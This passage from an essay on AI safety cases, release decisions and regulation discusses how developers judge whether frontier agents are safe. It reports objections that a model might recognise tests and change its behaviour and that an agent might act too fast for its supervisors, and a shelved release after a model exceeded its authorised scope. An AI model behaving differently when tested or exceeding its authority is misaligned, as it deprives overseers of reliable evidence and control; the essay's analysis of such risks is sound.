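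A good safety case can expose this sort of weakness. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a case for AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. The case rests partly on the claim that a supervised agent could cause harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans. The analysis lists more than 40 objections and rates their importance. One is that even a clumsy agent might act too fast for its supervisors. Another, rated high for the inability argument, is that a model might recognise the tests and change its behaviour. Human performance varied so much that the comparison between people and the model was reversed on two of the five tasks.

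Another objection is that two of the claims rely on the same testing method. If that method is flawed, both claims may fail together, which would be a common-cause failure in the argument.

A reviewer still has to decide whether the open objections are serious enough to stop a release. The safety case has moved the judgement from choosing a pass mark to assessing an argument. This is an improvement if the reviewer is independent and the developer publishes the objections. If the developer appoints the reviewer and keeps the objections private, outsiders see only another approval.

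Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics say safety cases give false assurance. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of how well safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute objects that AI safety cases wrongly equate a reliable model with a safe situation. Car makers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, even if the contract forbids it. Similarly, people hold very long conversations with chatbots, which can weaken the effect of safety training. A safety case that covers only answers to short questions would leave this out. The essay proposes bringing in outside experts on the harm in question, who would also have to use their judgement.

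### What restraint can and cannot avoid

In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised. OpenAI could make this decision without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. As with the bird tests, failing a test can justify a refusal even if passing it would not have proved the model safe.

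OpenAI still had to decide how much unreliability was too much. If a model exceeds its authority in one task in 1,000, it will do so a million times in a billion tasks. Most of those breaches might be trivial, such as opening a file the user had not mentioned, but a few might be serious.

The critique applies again when a developer wants to end its restraint. Suppose a company retrains a model that has exceeded its authority, and the new version passes all the tests that the old one failed. The company has to decide whether the model has learned to respect limits in general or only in those tests. New tests that were designed by outsiders and played no part in the training would provide better evidence, but the company would still be claiming that the model is safe based on a limited set of tests.

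Shelving a release also leaves the model inside the company, where employees may continue to use it. Collman and colleagues criticised Anthropic's policy for setting standards for deployment and security but not for training, which they think can itself be dangerous. Restraint by one company also has a limited effect if its competitors continue. If five companies each had an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, the total annual risk would be about 4.9%. If one stopped, the total would fall only to about 3.9%.

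A developer can also release a model to a few hundred people before releasing it to millions, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. This gives the developer some service experience while fewer people can misuse the model. It works best for failures that appear early and often, and the developer has to keep the design unchanged long enough to learn from them.

Casper and colleagues recommend that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, and set out 15 goals for such rules. A requirement to keep records and disclose risks does not depend on an agreed probability of disaster, so it avoids most of Downer's objection. Officials would still have to decide which developers the rules covered and what they had to disclose. They could correct a mistake in the rules the following year, but a decision to release a model that turned out to be catastrophic could not be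 corrected that way.
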